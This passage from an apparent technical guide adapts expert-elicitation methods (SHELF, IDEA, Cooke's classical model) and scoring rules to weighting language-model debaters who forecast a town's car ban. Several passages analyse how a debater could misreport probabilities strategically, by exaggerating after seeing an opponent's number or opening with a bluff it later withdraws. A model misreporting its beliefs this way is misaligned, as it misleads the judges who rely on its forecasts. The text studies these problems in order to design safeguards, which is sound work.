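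Experts can misunderstand even a carefully worded question. In one project on valve failures, the experts discovered only at the workshop that they understood "common cause failure" in several ways, although they all used the term at work. In another project, on human error, one expert kept answering the wrong question through two workshops, and the lead integrator left that expert's answers out. An analyst running a debate could guard against this by having each debater restate the question and work through an imaginary outcome before giving a number.

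The guidance has no method for giving experts different weights and lists this as future work.

### SHELF

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, a package of documents, templates and software. The University of Sheffield, which offers the package, says that even an untrained facilitator should be able to run a competent elicitation by following it carefully.

The experts start with the same summary of the evidence, and each privately writes down judgments about the quantity. The facilitator turns these judgments into curves and shows them together, and the experts discuss why they differ. The experts then judge the quantity as a group, the facilitator fits a distribution to the result, and the group checks whether it accepts what the distribution implies.

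The private judgments can take several forms. Suppose we ask an expert by what percentage nitrogen dioxide at the market square will fall in the first year of the car ban. She would be very surprised by anything outside 0% to 35%. The table shows how she could express this belief with each of three methods.

| Method | What the expert does | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quartile | Names the median, then the value that splits each half into two equally likely parts | 12%, 17% and 22% |
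| Tertile | Names two values that split the range into three equally likely parts | About 14% and 20% |
| Roulette | Places 20 chips, each worth 5% probability, in bins five points wide, starting at 0% | 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 chips |

With the quartile method, she can test her answer by imagining four bets with the same prize: that the fall will be below 12%, between 12% and 17%, between 17% and 22%, or above 22%. If she prefers one, she should move the boundaries. With tertiles she compares three bets, which some people find easier. Roulette suits people who think in pictures, because their chips form a rough bar chart. But the analyst has to choose the bins, and an expert may spread chips across all of them just because they are there.

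Quartiles and tertiles describe the middle of a distribution, and the fitted curve determines the tails. The choice of curve therefore matters if the decision depends on extremes. A normal curve through the expert's quartiles gives a chance of about 0.1% that pollution will fall by more than 40%. A Student-t curve with three degrees of freedom, which has thicker tails, passes through the same quartiles and gives about 2%. Nothing the expert said favours either curve. If the council is worried about a collapse in shop takings, the analyst should ask directly for the chance of one, or for the 5% and 95% quantiles that Cooke's model uses for scoring.

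### The rational impartial observer

After the discussion, the SHELF facilitator asks the experts what a rational impartial observer would believe after reading their judgments and hearing the whole discussion. The experts do not have to pretend that they hold the same belief. An expert can still think that pollution will fall by 25% while accepting that such an observer would lean towards 18%.

This lets the quality of an argument affect the result, which averaging cannot do. Suppose debater B predicts a 12% fall in takings because of what happened in two other towns, and debater A points out that both towns lost their largest department store in the same year. A reasonable observer would move towards A's forecast of a 2% fall. The average of the two forecasts stays at 7% unless B accepts the point and changes its forecast.

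Like the observer, a debate judge has no forecast to defend and hears both sides before forming a view. But the observer is imaginary and rational by definition. A real judge may miss the point about the department stores or, if the point is false, believe it anyway because A put it well. The experts in a SHELF session are also supposed to correct each other's misunderstandings, whereas a debater gains nothing by correcting a mistake that helps its own side.

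The step in which the group agrees is the hardest to transfer. If A and B had to agree on what an impartial observer would believe, each would say that the observer sided with it, because in a zero-sum game any concession helps the opponent. The judge would have to write the observer's distribution alone. It could answer SHELF's questions after the debate by giving its own quartiles and its reasons for them. This would at least let others see how far each argument had moved the judge.

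The SHELF group also weights its experts, but implicitly. The observer's distribution may end up close to one expert's because of that expert's evidence or because of their manner. A judge can check its impression of the debaters against their scores on seed questions. If the judge's distribution nearly matches B's, although A did much better on the seed questions, the judge should be able to name the argument that justified this.

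### IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is meant to keep the benefits of discussion without making the group agree. Each expert first investigates the question and gives a private estimate. The facilitator then shows the group all the estimates, ideally without names, and leads a discussion, in person or online, of the evidence and the question's meaning. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate, and the analyst combines these second estimates with a formula. The formula can weight the experts equally or by past performance, so IDEA is easier to combine with Cooke's scoring than SHELF is.

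The protocol was tested in a forecasting tournament started in 2011 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. About 150 people took part over four years, typically in groups of ten. They forecast the answers to political, economic and military questions that would be settled within about a year, such as whether Turkey would release an imprisoned Kurdish leader by a certain date.

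Under IDEA, the debater gives three probabilities for an event. If the claim is that shop vacancy will rise above 12%, the analyst first asks the debater to think of reasons why this might not happen and to give the lowest plausible probability. The debater then thinks of reasons why it might happen and gives the highest plausible probability, followed by a best estimate. The answers might be 10%, 45% and 30%.

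Only the best estimate, 30%, can be scored. It is unclear what it would mean for the true probability of a single event to lie between 10% and 45%, since the event either happens or does not. The lower and upper numbers are meant to make the expert consider both sides before giving a best estimate. They may be especially useful for a debater, whose assigned role gives it practice in thinking of reasons for only one side.

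For quantities, IDEA asks the expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the first two. A debater might answer that nitrogen dioxide will fall by 9% to 25%, with a best guess of 17% and 60% confidence in the range. The expert chooses a range and then states their confidence in it, instead of having to find a range that deserves exactly 90% confidence. Experiments with people suggest that this reduces overconfidence.

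The drawback is that experts give ranges with different levels of confidence, which the analyst has to convert to a common level before comparing or scoring them. The simplest conversion stretches the range in proportion. To go from 60% to 90% confidence, the analyst multiplies each bound's distance from the best guess by 1.5, which gives a range from 5% to 29%. Fitting a normal curve to the same answers gives a range from about 1% to 33%. If pollution then fell by 31%, the debater's same answers would be scored as wrong under the first conversion and right under the second. The analyst should therefore announce the conversion in advance or ask for fixed quantiles instead.

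### Before or after the argument

Debaters could give probabilities before the speeches, after them, or both. Probabilities given beforehand show what each debater believed before it heard the other side, and they take little work to collect because nobody has to argue first. But they leave out anything the debaters learn during the debate. If A does not know about the department stores until B mentions them, A's first forecast is worse than it needs to be.

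Probabilities given after the debate can use all the evidence, but arguing may also have changed them. Prasad and Nguyen's models, for instance, grew more confident of winning as they argued. A debater that has spent three rounds defending the shops' prospects may be persuaded by its own speeches. If the two debaters give similar final probabilities, the judge cannot tell from the numbers alone whether both weighed the evidence or one followed the other, as B did with A's calculation in the pipe study.

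Asking twice, as IDEA does, lets the judge see how an estimate changes. If B's estimate of the fall in takings goes from 12% to 8% after B hears about the department stores, that is useful evidence that the objection had force. The drawbacks are the extra elicitation and having to decide which answer to score.

The seed questions have to follow the same design as the target questions. If the debaters answer seed questions without debating them first but answer target questions after a debate, the score measures how well they forecast when they have no position to defend. To measure how well they forecast after arguing, the analyst would have to stage a debate on each seed question too. Ten seed questions would require ten extra debates, which would be very expensive with human judges. The debaters could argue the seed questions without a judge, but they might argue differently if nobody was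 deciding who won.

### Private or open, revisable or fixed

If the debaters announce their numbers one after the other, the second has an advantage. Suppose A predicts a 2% fall in takings, B expects a 12% fall, and the judge will average the two numbers. If B answers honestly, the average is 7%. But B has seen A's number, so it can say 22% and bring the average to exactly 12%. Sealed answers prevent B from calculating the number it needs this precisely, though B can still exaggerate if it guesses what A will say.

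Privacy also has a drawback, because an opponent cannot criticise a number it has not seen. The best objection to B's forecast may be that no comparable town has ever lost 25% of its takings, and A can raise it only after seeing that B's range goes that far. Both debaters could submit sealed numbers, and the analyst could then reveal them together before the speeches. The judge should not reveal which way it leans until the final numbers are in. On the valve project, the NRC staff sponsoring the work were supposed only to observe, but their comments put pressure on the experts.

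Allowing revisions lets debaters learn from each other, but if only the last answer counts, a debater can open with an extreme number to impress the judge and withdraw it just before scoring. Scoring only the first answer would give a debater no reason to admit that it was wrong. A workable rule might be to allow one revision, require a reason for it, show the judge both numbers and score both. This would penalize an opening bluff while still rewarding a debater that changes its mind for a good reason. It would also double the number of answers debaters must give on the seed questions.

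### Safeguards for people and for language models

Some procedures in these protocols exist because experts are human. NUREG-2255 warns that people are usually too tired to concentrate after three days in a row, and recommends two or three minutes of silence after each presentation so that the others can think. It has experts take turns so that a persuasive or senior colleague does not dominate, and reminds them that they are not there to represent their employers. In NUREG-1150, the analysts held the training and the first technical meeting back to back to save on travel.

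A language model does not get tired, need to travel or have a superior in the room. The analyst can question each debater in a separate session at almost no expense. In 1989, such a session would have taken three people two hours. Two copies of the same model are not independent even in separate sessions, because they learned from the same text and will tend to make the same mistakes. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two engineers from different laboratories. Choosing different models would be a better substitute for the NRC's search for varied experts than questioning two copies separately.

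Other safeguards may still be needed for different reasons. A model's answers could get worse towards the end of a long transcript, even though it doesn't tire. It may not defer to seniority but still give way to an opponent that sounds certain, or to a number the judge happens to mention. Lorenz and Fritz's study showed that overconfidence remains a problem. An experiment would have to settle whether asking for the extremes first widens models' ranges, as it does people's.

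Such an experiment would be much easier with models than with people, because an engineer who has already given a best guess cannot forget it and start over by giving the extremes first. With a model, an analyst can restart from the same point as often as necessary, change the order of the questions or attribute the same argument to a professor and then to a student, and measure how much the probabilities change.

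## Scoring calibration and information

Once the debaters have answered the seed questions, the analyst can use a spreadsheet to calculate the classical model's two scores for each debater, one for calibration and one for information.

### The calibration score

A debater's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four intervals. If the debater is perfectly calibrated, 5% of true answers should fall below its lowest quantile, 45% between that and the median, 45% between the median and the highest quantile, and 5% above that. These expected shares are *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts how many true answers fell in each interval and divides by the number of seed questions, *N*, to get the observed shares, *s*.

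Suppose the debaters answer ten seed questions about towns that have already closed streets to cars. For debater A, one true answer falls in the lowest interval, four in each of the two middle intervals, and one in the highest. For debater B, the counts are 4, 1, 2 and 3. Seven true answers fall outside B's ranges, when only about one should.

For each interval, the analyst multiplies *s* by the natural logarithm of *s/p*, then adds up the four results. The sum is zero if the observed shares equal the expected ones, and it grows as they differ more.

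| Interval | *p* | A's *s* | A's *s* ln(*s/p*) | B's *s* | B's *s* ln(*s/p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.0693 | 0.4 | 0.4 × ln 8 = 0.8318 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.4 × ln 0.889 = −0.0471 | 0.1 | 0.1 × ln 0.222 = −0.1504 |
| 50% to 95% | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.4 × ln 0.889 = −0.0471 | 0.2 | 0.2 × ln 0.444 = −0.1622 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.0693 | 0.3 | 0.3 × ln 6 = 0.5375 |
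| Sum | | | 0.0444 | | 1.0567 |

Multiplying each sum by 2*N*, which is 20 here, gives 0.89 for A and 21.13 for B. The analyst then calculates how often a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. With enough seeds, such an expert's results follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the fourth share is fixed once the other three are known. The probability of a result of 0.89 or more is 0.83, which is A's calibration score. The probability of 21.13 or more is 0.0001, which is B's. In a spreadsheet, CHISQ.DIST.RT(0.89, 3) returns A's score.

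An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. In the worked example on TU Delft's *Calibration score* page, the four intervals contain 4, 3, 0 and 1 of an expert's eight answers, which gives a score of about 0.0003.

A's 0.83 is the highest score possible with ten seeds, because a perfect score would require half an answer in each outer interval. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, note that a perfect score of 1 takes at least 20 seeds and warn against reading much into differences between good scores. In their example, two experts gave the same 5% and 95% quantiles for ten questions, and one of them scored 0.83. The other expert gave different medians on four questions and was exactly right on all four, but scored only 0.39 because the formula counts an answer equal to the median as falling below it.

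Low scores are more revealing. If one of the four answers below B's ranges had fallen just inside them, B's counts would have been 3, 2, 2 and 3, and its score would have been 0.0018. That is 18 times higher but still very poor. Human experts often score poorly too. Hanea and Nane plotted the scores of 322 experts from studies before 2006, and 73% of the scores were below 0.05, the level at which statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis.

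In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2022) stresses that the model uses the language of hypothesis testing only to measure fit, and that ten seeds can show only gross differences between experts. A common rule of thumb for this kind of test is that each interval should have at least five expected answers, though analysts often settle for one. With ten seeds, each outer interval has only 0.5 expected answers, so the chi-square distribution is a rough approximation. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) reports that a perfectly calibrated expert's average score, which should be 0.50, is about 0.40 with ten seeds.

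The calculation also assumes that the seeds are independent. If all ten towns closed their streets during the same recession, a debater that underestimated the recession could be wrong in the same direction ten times, and this would count as ten separate mistakes. Choosing towns in different countries that closed their streets in different years would help. The analyst should also give both debaters the same number of seeds, because the same imperfect shares produce a lower score when *N* is larger.

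### The information score

The information score penalises ranges that are too wide to be useful, such as a forecast that a drive will take between one minute and six hours. It compares each of a debater's distributions with what Cooke calls the background measure, a distribution that expresses almost no knowledge. The background measure is usually flat, so every value in some range is equally likely.

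The analyst has to choose that range, called the intrinsic range. Under the usual overshoot rule, the analyst starts with the smallest interval that contains every debater's quantiles and, if the question is a seed, the true answer. The analyst then extends the interval at each end by 10% of its length. For the change in shop takings, A's quantiles were −10%, −2% and +6%, and B's were −25%, −12% and −2%. The smallest interval runs from −25% to +6%, a length of 31 points. Adding 3.1 points at each end gives an intrinsic range from −28.1% to +9.1%, which is 37.2 points long.

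Because the debaters gave only three quantiles, the analyst spreads the probability evenly within each of the four intervals. The information score for the question is the sum of *p* ln(*p/r*) over those intervals, where *p* is the probability the debater gives the interval and *r* is the share of the intrinsic range it covers. A's second interval, for example, runs from −10 to −2, so *r* is 8/37.2, or 0.215. A puts 45% of its probability there, about twice as much as the flat distribution would.

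| Interval | *p* | A's *r* | A's *p* ln(*p/r*) | B's *r* | B's *p* ln(*p/r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0.487 | −0.114 | 0.083 | −0.026 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.45 | 0.215 | 0.332 | 0.349 | 0.114 |
| 50% to 95% | 0.45 | 0.215 | 0.332 | 0.269 | 0.232 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0.083 | −0.026 | 0.298 | −0.089 |
| Sum | | | about 0.53 | | about 0.23 |

A is more informative than B on this question, whether or not A is right. A debater's overall information score is the average over all its seed questions.

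The information score changes slowly because it is logarithmic. Halving the width of a range adds about 0.6 to the score, however narrow the range already is. On a scale from 0 to 100, for instance, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. Calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, whereas Cooke reports that information scores within a panel typically differ by less than a factor of three.

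This difference is deliberate. The classical model multiplies the two scores and ignores experts whose calibration is below a cut-off, so calibration dominates and information mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated. If A and B had average information scores of 0.53 and 0.23, B would have to halve all its ranges about 7,000 times to match A's combined score, even if the narrower ranges missed no more answers than before.

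An expert who gives a wide range can still score high on information if she concentrates her probability in a small part of it. In Hanea and Nane's chapter, an expert with quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 scores about 1.15, as does the expert who said 40, 50 and 60. Her 90% range is three times as wide, but she puts 45% of her probability between 15 and 17.

A debater's information score also depends on its opponent's answers. If B had given −60% as its 5% quantile for takings, the intrinsic range would have been much wider and A's score would have risen from 0.53 to 1.19. This matters less on a panel of ten than in a debate between two, and less when the analyst fixes the range before anyone answers, as Hanea and Nane suggest for percentages. A very wide range, however, makes everyone look informative. With an overshoot of 100% instead of 10%, A would score 1.28 and B 0.97, so A's lead would shrink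 from a factor of 2.3 to 1.3.

When a quantity might be ten or a thousand, such as the number of bacteria in a water sample, analysts use a background that is flat on a logarithmic scale rather than a linear one.

### Yes-or-no claims

To test calibration on yes-or-no claims, the analyst has to group claims with similar probabilities, because a single probability, such as a 30% chance that vacancy will rise above 12%, has no intervals for the answer to fall in. *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) describes how Cooke's method does this with ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%. The midpoint of each bin, such as 15% for the second, is the share of its claims expected to come true.

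For a bin with *n* claims, midpoint *p* and observed share *s*, the analyst computes 2*n* × [*s* ln(*s/p*) + (1 − *s*) ln((1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*))]. The analyst then adds up the results for all bins and compares the total with a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom, one for each bin.

Suppose debater A answers 20 yes-or-no seeds. It puts ten claims in the 10–20% bin, and three come true. It puts the other ten in the 70–80% bin, and six come true. The first bin contributes 1.44 and the second 1.08, for a total of 2.52. With ten degrees of freedom, the calibration score is 0.99.

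That score is far too high, because the test allows for chance error in all ten bins, even though eight are empty and add nothing to the total. With two degrees of freedom, one for each bin that A used, the score would be 0.28. The approximation also needs many claims in each bin. Hanea and Nane cite a rule of thumb that each bin should have at least four expected successes and four expected failures. Meeting it takes 80 claims in the 0–10% bin alone and 288 across all ten bins.

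Hanea and Nane therefore proposed a measure that needs no such approximation. It measures how surprising the total number of claims that came true would be if every claim's probability were the midpoint of its bin. A computer can calculate the exact distribution of this total, even for a handful of claims. The score is twice the smaller of two sums: the probability of a higher total plus half the probability of the observed total, and the probability of a lower total plus that same half.

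In A's case the expected total is 1.5 + 7.5 = 9, and nine claims came true, so the score is almost exactly 1. But A was too low in one bin and too high in the other, and the two errors cancelled out. In an extreme case, if all ten claims in a debater's lowest bin came true and none of the ten in its highest bin did, the debater would still get a perfect score, because it expected ten successes and there were ten, while Cooke's test would give it practically zero.

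Both measures also had problems in simulations. Hanea and Nane simulated perfectly calibrated experts and found that, with ten questions, Cooke's test gave scores above 0.8 more often than scores below 0.3. Their measure did not separate experts well with ten questions, and it was still unstable near the top of the scale with 25. They also tried both measures on 84 people who had answered at least ten questions in the IARPA forecasting tournament. The measures often gave conflicting scores. One person who had answered 13 questions scored 0.94 on Cooke's test and 0.21 on the new measure. Hanea and Nane conclude that their measure needs more work. Neither measure is safe to use on the yes-or-no claims in a single debate.

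### Scores for single claims

Meteorologists and forecasting websites more often score each claim separately and average the scores. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the main formulas. In the versions below, a lower score is better.

The Brier score, which Rahman and colleagues used for their judges, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A debater that gives a 30% chance of high vacancy therefore scores 0.3², or 0.09, if vacancy stays low and 0.7², or 0.49, if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the Brier score is strictly proper, so a debater gets its best expected score only by stating the probability it believes. If it believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, its expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Only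 the second term depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A debater that believes 30% expects to score 0.21 if it states 30% and 0.25 if it states 10%.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the debater assigned to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If a debater assigns a 1% probability to an event that happens, its Brier score is 0.98 and its logarithmic score is 4.6. At 0.1%, the Brier score barely changes but the logarithmic score rises to 6.9, and at 0% the logarithmic score is infinite.

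The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to quantities. Any threshold turns a quantity into a yes-or-no claim, such as "takings will fall by more than 5%". The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all possible thresholds. Formally, it is the integral of (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² over every value *x*, where *F*(*x*) is the probability the debater gives to an answer of *x* or less, *y* is the true answer, and 1{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 when *y* ≤ *x* and 0 otherwise. If takings fall by 8%, A's distribution scores 3.5 and B's 2.9. B's range is wider, but its median is closer to the truth.

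These scores have units, in this case percentage points, which makes them awkward to average across questions. A question about takings in thousands of euros might have a score in the hundreds, which would swamp the rest. Real World Data Science's *Choosing the right forecast* (2023) describes a rescaled version of the CRPS that avoids this. The logarithmic score does not depend on scale either, but one very surprising answer can distort its average. A simpler solution is to divide each question's CRPS by a width that the analyst fixed before the debaters answered. The score then stays proper, which it might not if the width depended on their answers.

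The choice of scoring formula can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose one of ten events happens, and one forecaster said 1% for all ten while another said 25%. Lower scores are better on both formulas used here. The first forecaster does better on the average Brier score, with 0.098 against 0.113, but the second does better on the average logarithmic score, with 0.40 against 0.47. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can disagree in this way about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data. An analyst who worries most about a debater dismissing a real disaster should choose the logarithmic score before seeing any results.

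### Two rain forecasters

Cooke has argued for decades that single-claim scores are a bad way to evaluate experts because they reward honesty, which is not the same as quality. In one of his examples, an expert gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads. Each toss gets the same score whether it lands heads or tails, so the average score is the same for 100 heads in a row as for 50 heads and 50 tails, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence against the expert's probabilities.

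*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) gives a more elaborate example in which two experts forecast rain on 1,000 days. Each expert uses ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, and assigns each probability to 100 days.

| Stated chance of rain | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
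| Rainy days, expert 1 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 |
| Rainy days, expert 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

Expert 1 is perfectly calibrated, whereas it almost never rains on the days when expert 2 forecasts a 45% chance of rain. Yet expert 2 has a much better Brier score, about 0.09 against 0.17. (Nane and Cooke use Brier's original scale, on which the figures are twice as large.) Expert 2 also has a better logarithmic score, 0.32 against 0.50. Cooke nevertheless warns strongly against basing decisions on expert 2's forecasts.

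This verdict seems wrong for most decisions. Suppose a market trader hires an awning whenever the stated chance of rain is above some threshold. Both experts use each probability equally often, so the trader pays for the same number of awnings with either. If the threshold is 50%, the trader gets wet on 125 days with expert 1 and on five with expert 2. The trader also does better with expert 2 at every other threshold between 5% and 95%, even though the trader takes the forecasts at face value. The council's vote on the car ban is a decision of this kind.

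The example shows that a judge cannot tell from a Brier score whether to take an expert's numbers literally. An insurer selling cover against rain would lose heavily by pricing it at 55% on days when rain is almost certain. A judge who knew expert 2's record could also do better than the trader by reading every forecast below 50% as "dry". But expert 2's probabilities are not extreme enough, and Nane and Cooke themselves say that such underconfidence is relatively rare among experts. The Brier score penalizes overconfidence, the common mistake, much more heavily. An expert who says 95% for events that happen 60% of the time averages 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

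Cooke has a better example against the CRPS. Suppose that the true answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One expert spreads her probability evenly from 0 to 0.7, so she rules out 30% of the answers that will occur. Another spreads his evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and rules out 60% of them. Both have an expected CRPS of 0.197, because his narrower range makes up for his extra misses. A perfect forecaster's expected CRPS would be 0.167. If the council needs to know how bad a loss could get, these two experts are not equally good. Given enough seeds, Cooke's calibration score would show the difference, but the CRPS would not.

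*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) argues for single-claim scores. It holds that a good forecast is as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated, and that a proper score measures this quality and encourages honesty. It also connects the scores to decisions like the councillors', which depend on whether a probability is above or below some threshold. The Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. A Brier score therefore suits a judge who does not know what threshold the council will use.

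### The comparison on 6,761 forecasts

Nane and Cooke (2024) compared the approaches on real forecasts, using 49 studies in which 526 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields. To combine questions with different units, they modified the CRPS by replacing the true answer with its position in the expert's distribution, *v*, which is 0.5 if the answer equals the expert's median and 0.95 if it equals the 95% quantile. The modified score is 1/3 − *v* + *v*², which is lowest when *v* is 0.5. The exact distribution of the total over several questions is known for a perfectly calibrated expert, so the analyst can turn the total into a calibration score without the chi-square approximation.

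They then combined each panel's distributions in several ways. The table gives the median results over the 49 studies. The last column shows how far, on average, the combined median was from the true answer, as a percentage of that answer.

| How the panel was combined | Calibration score | Information score | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.29 | 0.49 | 84% |
| Classical model, nobody excluded | 0.39 | 0.71 | 65% |
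| Classical model, optimised, weights varying by question | 0.64 | 1.09 | 60% |
| Weights from the modified CRPS | 0.34 | 0.75 | 65% |
| Only the expert whose medians were closest | 0.02 | 1.85 | 54% |

The modified CRPS did about as well as the simplest version of the classical model, and the optimised version did better than both. This comparison favours the optimised version, because Nane and Cooke tested it on the same questions they had used to optimise it. The experts in the last row had the smallest errors, but their ranges were very badly calibrated, so a judge takes a risk by trusting whichever debater's best guesses are usually closest.

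The comparison provides little evidence about ordinary single-claim scores. Nane and Cooke did not try weights based on the Brier or logarithmic score, and their changes to the CRPS made it improper, removing its main virtue. An expert whose answers all fall exactly at the median gets a better score than one who is perfectly calibrated, so experts can improve their scores by deliberately widening their ranges. The modified score also does not account for consistent bias. If every answer falls at an expert's 40% quantile, the total is the same as if half fell at the 40% quantile and half at the 60%.

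Rongen and colleagues then compared five calibration tests on 6,864 estimates from the same studies. They also simulated experts with known biases and confirmed that the modified CRPS rewards underconfidence and fails to detect consistent over- or underestimation, so they advise against using it. Two of the other tests penalized overconfidence, the most common fault, too lightly. They gave about 60% of experts a score above 0.05, compared with 27% for the chi-square test. Rongen and colleagues recommend keeping the chi-square test as the default.

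### Which scores suit a debate with few claims

The car-ban debate has only three factual target questions, too few for a calibration score. With one quantity, the score is 0.66 if the answer falls inside the debater's 90% range and 0.11 if it falls outside, however wide the range is. Single-claim scores are the only sensible choice for these questions once their answers are known. A Brier score for vacancy and a CRPS for takings at least reflect how close each debater came.

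Averages over a few claims are still noisy. Suppose ten events each have a 30% chance of happening. One debater correctly says 30% for all of them and the other says 50%. The first debater will have the better Brier score only about 65% of the time. The two will tie about 20% of the time, and the second debater will win the remaining 15%.

The choice of questions can also matter more than the choice of expert. In one study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. Nane and Cooke found that differences between the questions explained 55% of the variation in where the correct answers fell in the experts' distributions, while differences between the experts explained less than 2%. Both debaters should therefore answer the same seed questions, whichever score the analyst uses.

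If the analyst can find enough seeds, Cooke's two scores are the better choice for scoring them, because the judge can use them to decide whether to take a debater's ranges literally. In their chapter, Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seeds for studies with up to 35 target questions. With only five or six seeds, the calibration score is too coarse, and an average CRPS would make better use of the answers.

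Yes-or-no seeds are harder to use, since the binned tests need hundreds of claims, and Hanea and Nane say that analysts should not mix yes-or-no and quantity questions in the classical model. The analyst can often ask for a quantity instead. In the car-ban debate, the analyst could ask for the highest vacancy rate in the council's four upcoming surveys. The debaters would give three quantiles, as they do for takings and nitrogen dioxide, and the judge could read the chance of a rate above 12% from the resulting distribution. All the seeds would then be quantities too, and one pair of scores would cover the whole debate.

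## Turning scores into weights

To turn the classical model's two scores into weights that add up to 1, the analyst divides each debater's combined score by the total for all debaters. In symbols, debater *e*'s weight is

*w*(*e*) = *C*(*e*) × *I*(*e*) × 1{*C*(*e*) ≥ α} / *T*

where *C* is calibration, *I* is information and α is the cut-off. The term in braces is 1 when the debater reaches the cut-off and 0 otherwise, and *T* is the total of the products. The analyst then uses the weights to average the debaters' distributions, which gives the linear pool.

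No theorem proves that this is the best way to combine experts. Cooke compares the problem to designing a bicycle. The design has to obey Newton's laws but does not follow from them.

In the worked example from TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *3.7.3 The calibration score of the DM (2)*, three experts answer five invented questions about intelligence and success in life.

| | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
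|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.00004 | 1.418 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Expert 2 | 0.608 | 0.558 | 0.339 | 0.434 |
| Expert 3 | 0.327 | 1.354 | 0.443 | 0.566 |

Expert 1 is the most informative but gets almost no weight. Expert 2 is the best calibrated but gets less weight than expert 3, who has about half the calibration score and 2.4 times the information score.

On the first question, expert 1 put the answer between 2 and 7, and the others put it between 20 and 34. The true answer was 24. The weighted pool has a median of 24.5 and a 90% range from 20 to 33. With equal weights, the median is 21.8 and the 90% range is from 2.6 to 32, because a third of the pool comes from expert 1.

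The formula gives more precise weights than the scores justify. Hanea and Nane's warning about differences between good calibration scores applies to expert 2, who missed one answer out of five, and expert 3, who missed two. If the analyst treated them as equally well calibrated, expert 3's weight would rise from 0.57 to 0.71.

### The cut-off

Cooke requires the weights to come from a strictly proper scoring rule. He rejects replacing the formula with a search for the weights that give the pool the best score on the seed questions because, on real data, such weights generally do not reflect how well each expert performed. An expert's influence would look haphazard, and experts might tilt their answers to get the result they wanted. The product of calibration and information meets Cooke's requirement only with a cut-off above zero, and only asymptotically, as the number of seeds grows without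 limit, so it is not guaranteed to do so with ten seeds.

Without a cut-off, an expert could in theory outscore any honest expert by making her ranges narrow enough. Suppose her ranges are so narrow that, on ten seeds, five answers fall below them and five above. Her calibration score is about five in ten billion, which is still more than zero, and her information score rises by about 0.6 each time she halves her ranges, with no upper limit. She would need over a billion halvings to match a good expert, so the loophole is more a theoretical problem than a practical one.

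The theory does not determine how high the cut-off should be, and analysts set it in three ways. In the optimised version, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, scores the resulting pool on the seeds as if it were one more expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the pool the highest combined score. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits this idea to Simon French. Optimising typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. A fixed threshold, usually 0.05 or 0.01, keeps everyone whose calibration is acceptable. An inclusive cut-off is low enough to keep everyone. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these studies, prefers the inclusive cut-off, and Cooke says it has worked well in practice although it is "not really consistent with the scoring rule philosophy".

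Experts with no weight can still affect the result, because their answers help set the intrinsic range for each question. Hanea and Nane describe a study of ice sheets in which only two experts had any weight in the optimised pool. Removing a third expert, whose weight was zero, lowered the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. They also describe a defence study in which three experts tied for the best calibration score and the optimised pool did worse than any of them alone.

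With two debaters, the optimised version can only keep both or keep the better calibrated one, so it always keeps at least one, even if both score very badly. A fixed threshold can exclude both, leaving a total weight of zero and no pool. This seems the better outcome, because the judge then learns that neither set of numbers is reliable. The analyst should choose the threshold before seeing any scores.

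### The car-ban debate

On the ten seed questions, debater A had a calibration score of 0.83 and debater B had 0.0001. Suppose their information scores were 0.6 and 1.6. B's ranges were much narrower, which helps to explain why seven true answers fell outside them. Suppose also that A's distribution gives a 30% chance that the highest vacancy rate in the council's surveys is above 12%, and B's gives an 80% chance.

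A's product is 0.498 and B's is 0.00016, so B's weight is about 0.0003. The pooled chance of high vacancy is 30.02%. With a cut-off of 0.05, B's weight is zero and the pooled chance is exactly 30%. Equal weights would give 55%.

The result is so lopsided because A's calibration score is 8,300 times B's, while B's information score is less than three times A's. A panel of ten will often include several people with decent scores, who share the weight, but a debate may have only one debater with a decent score.

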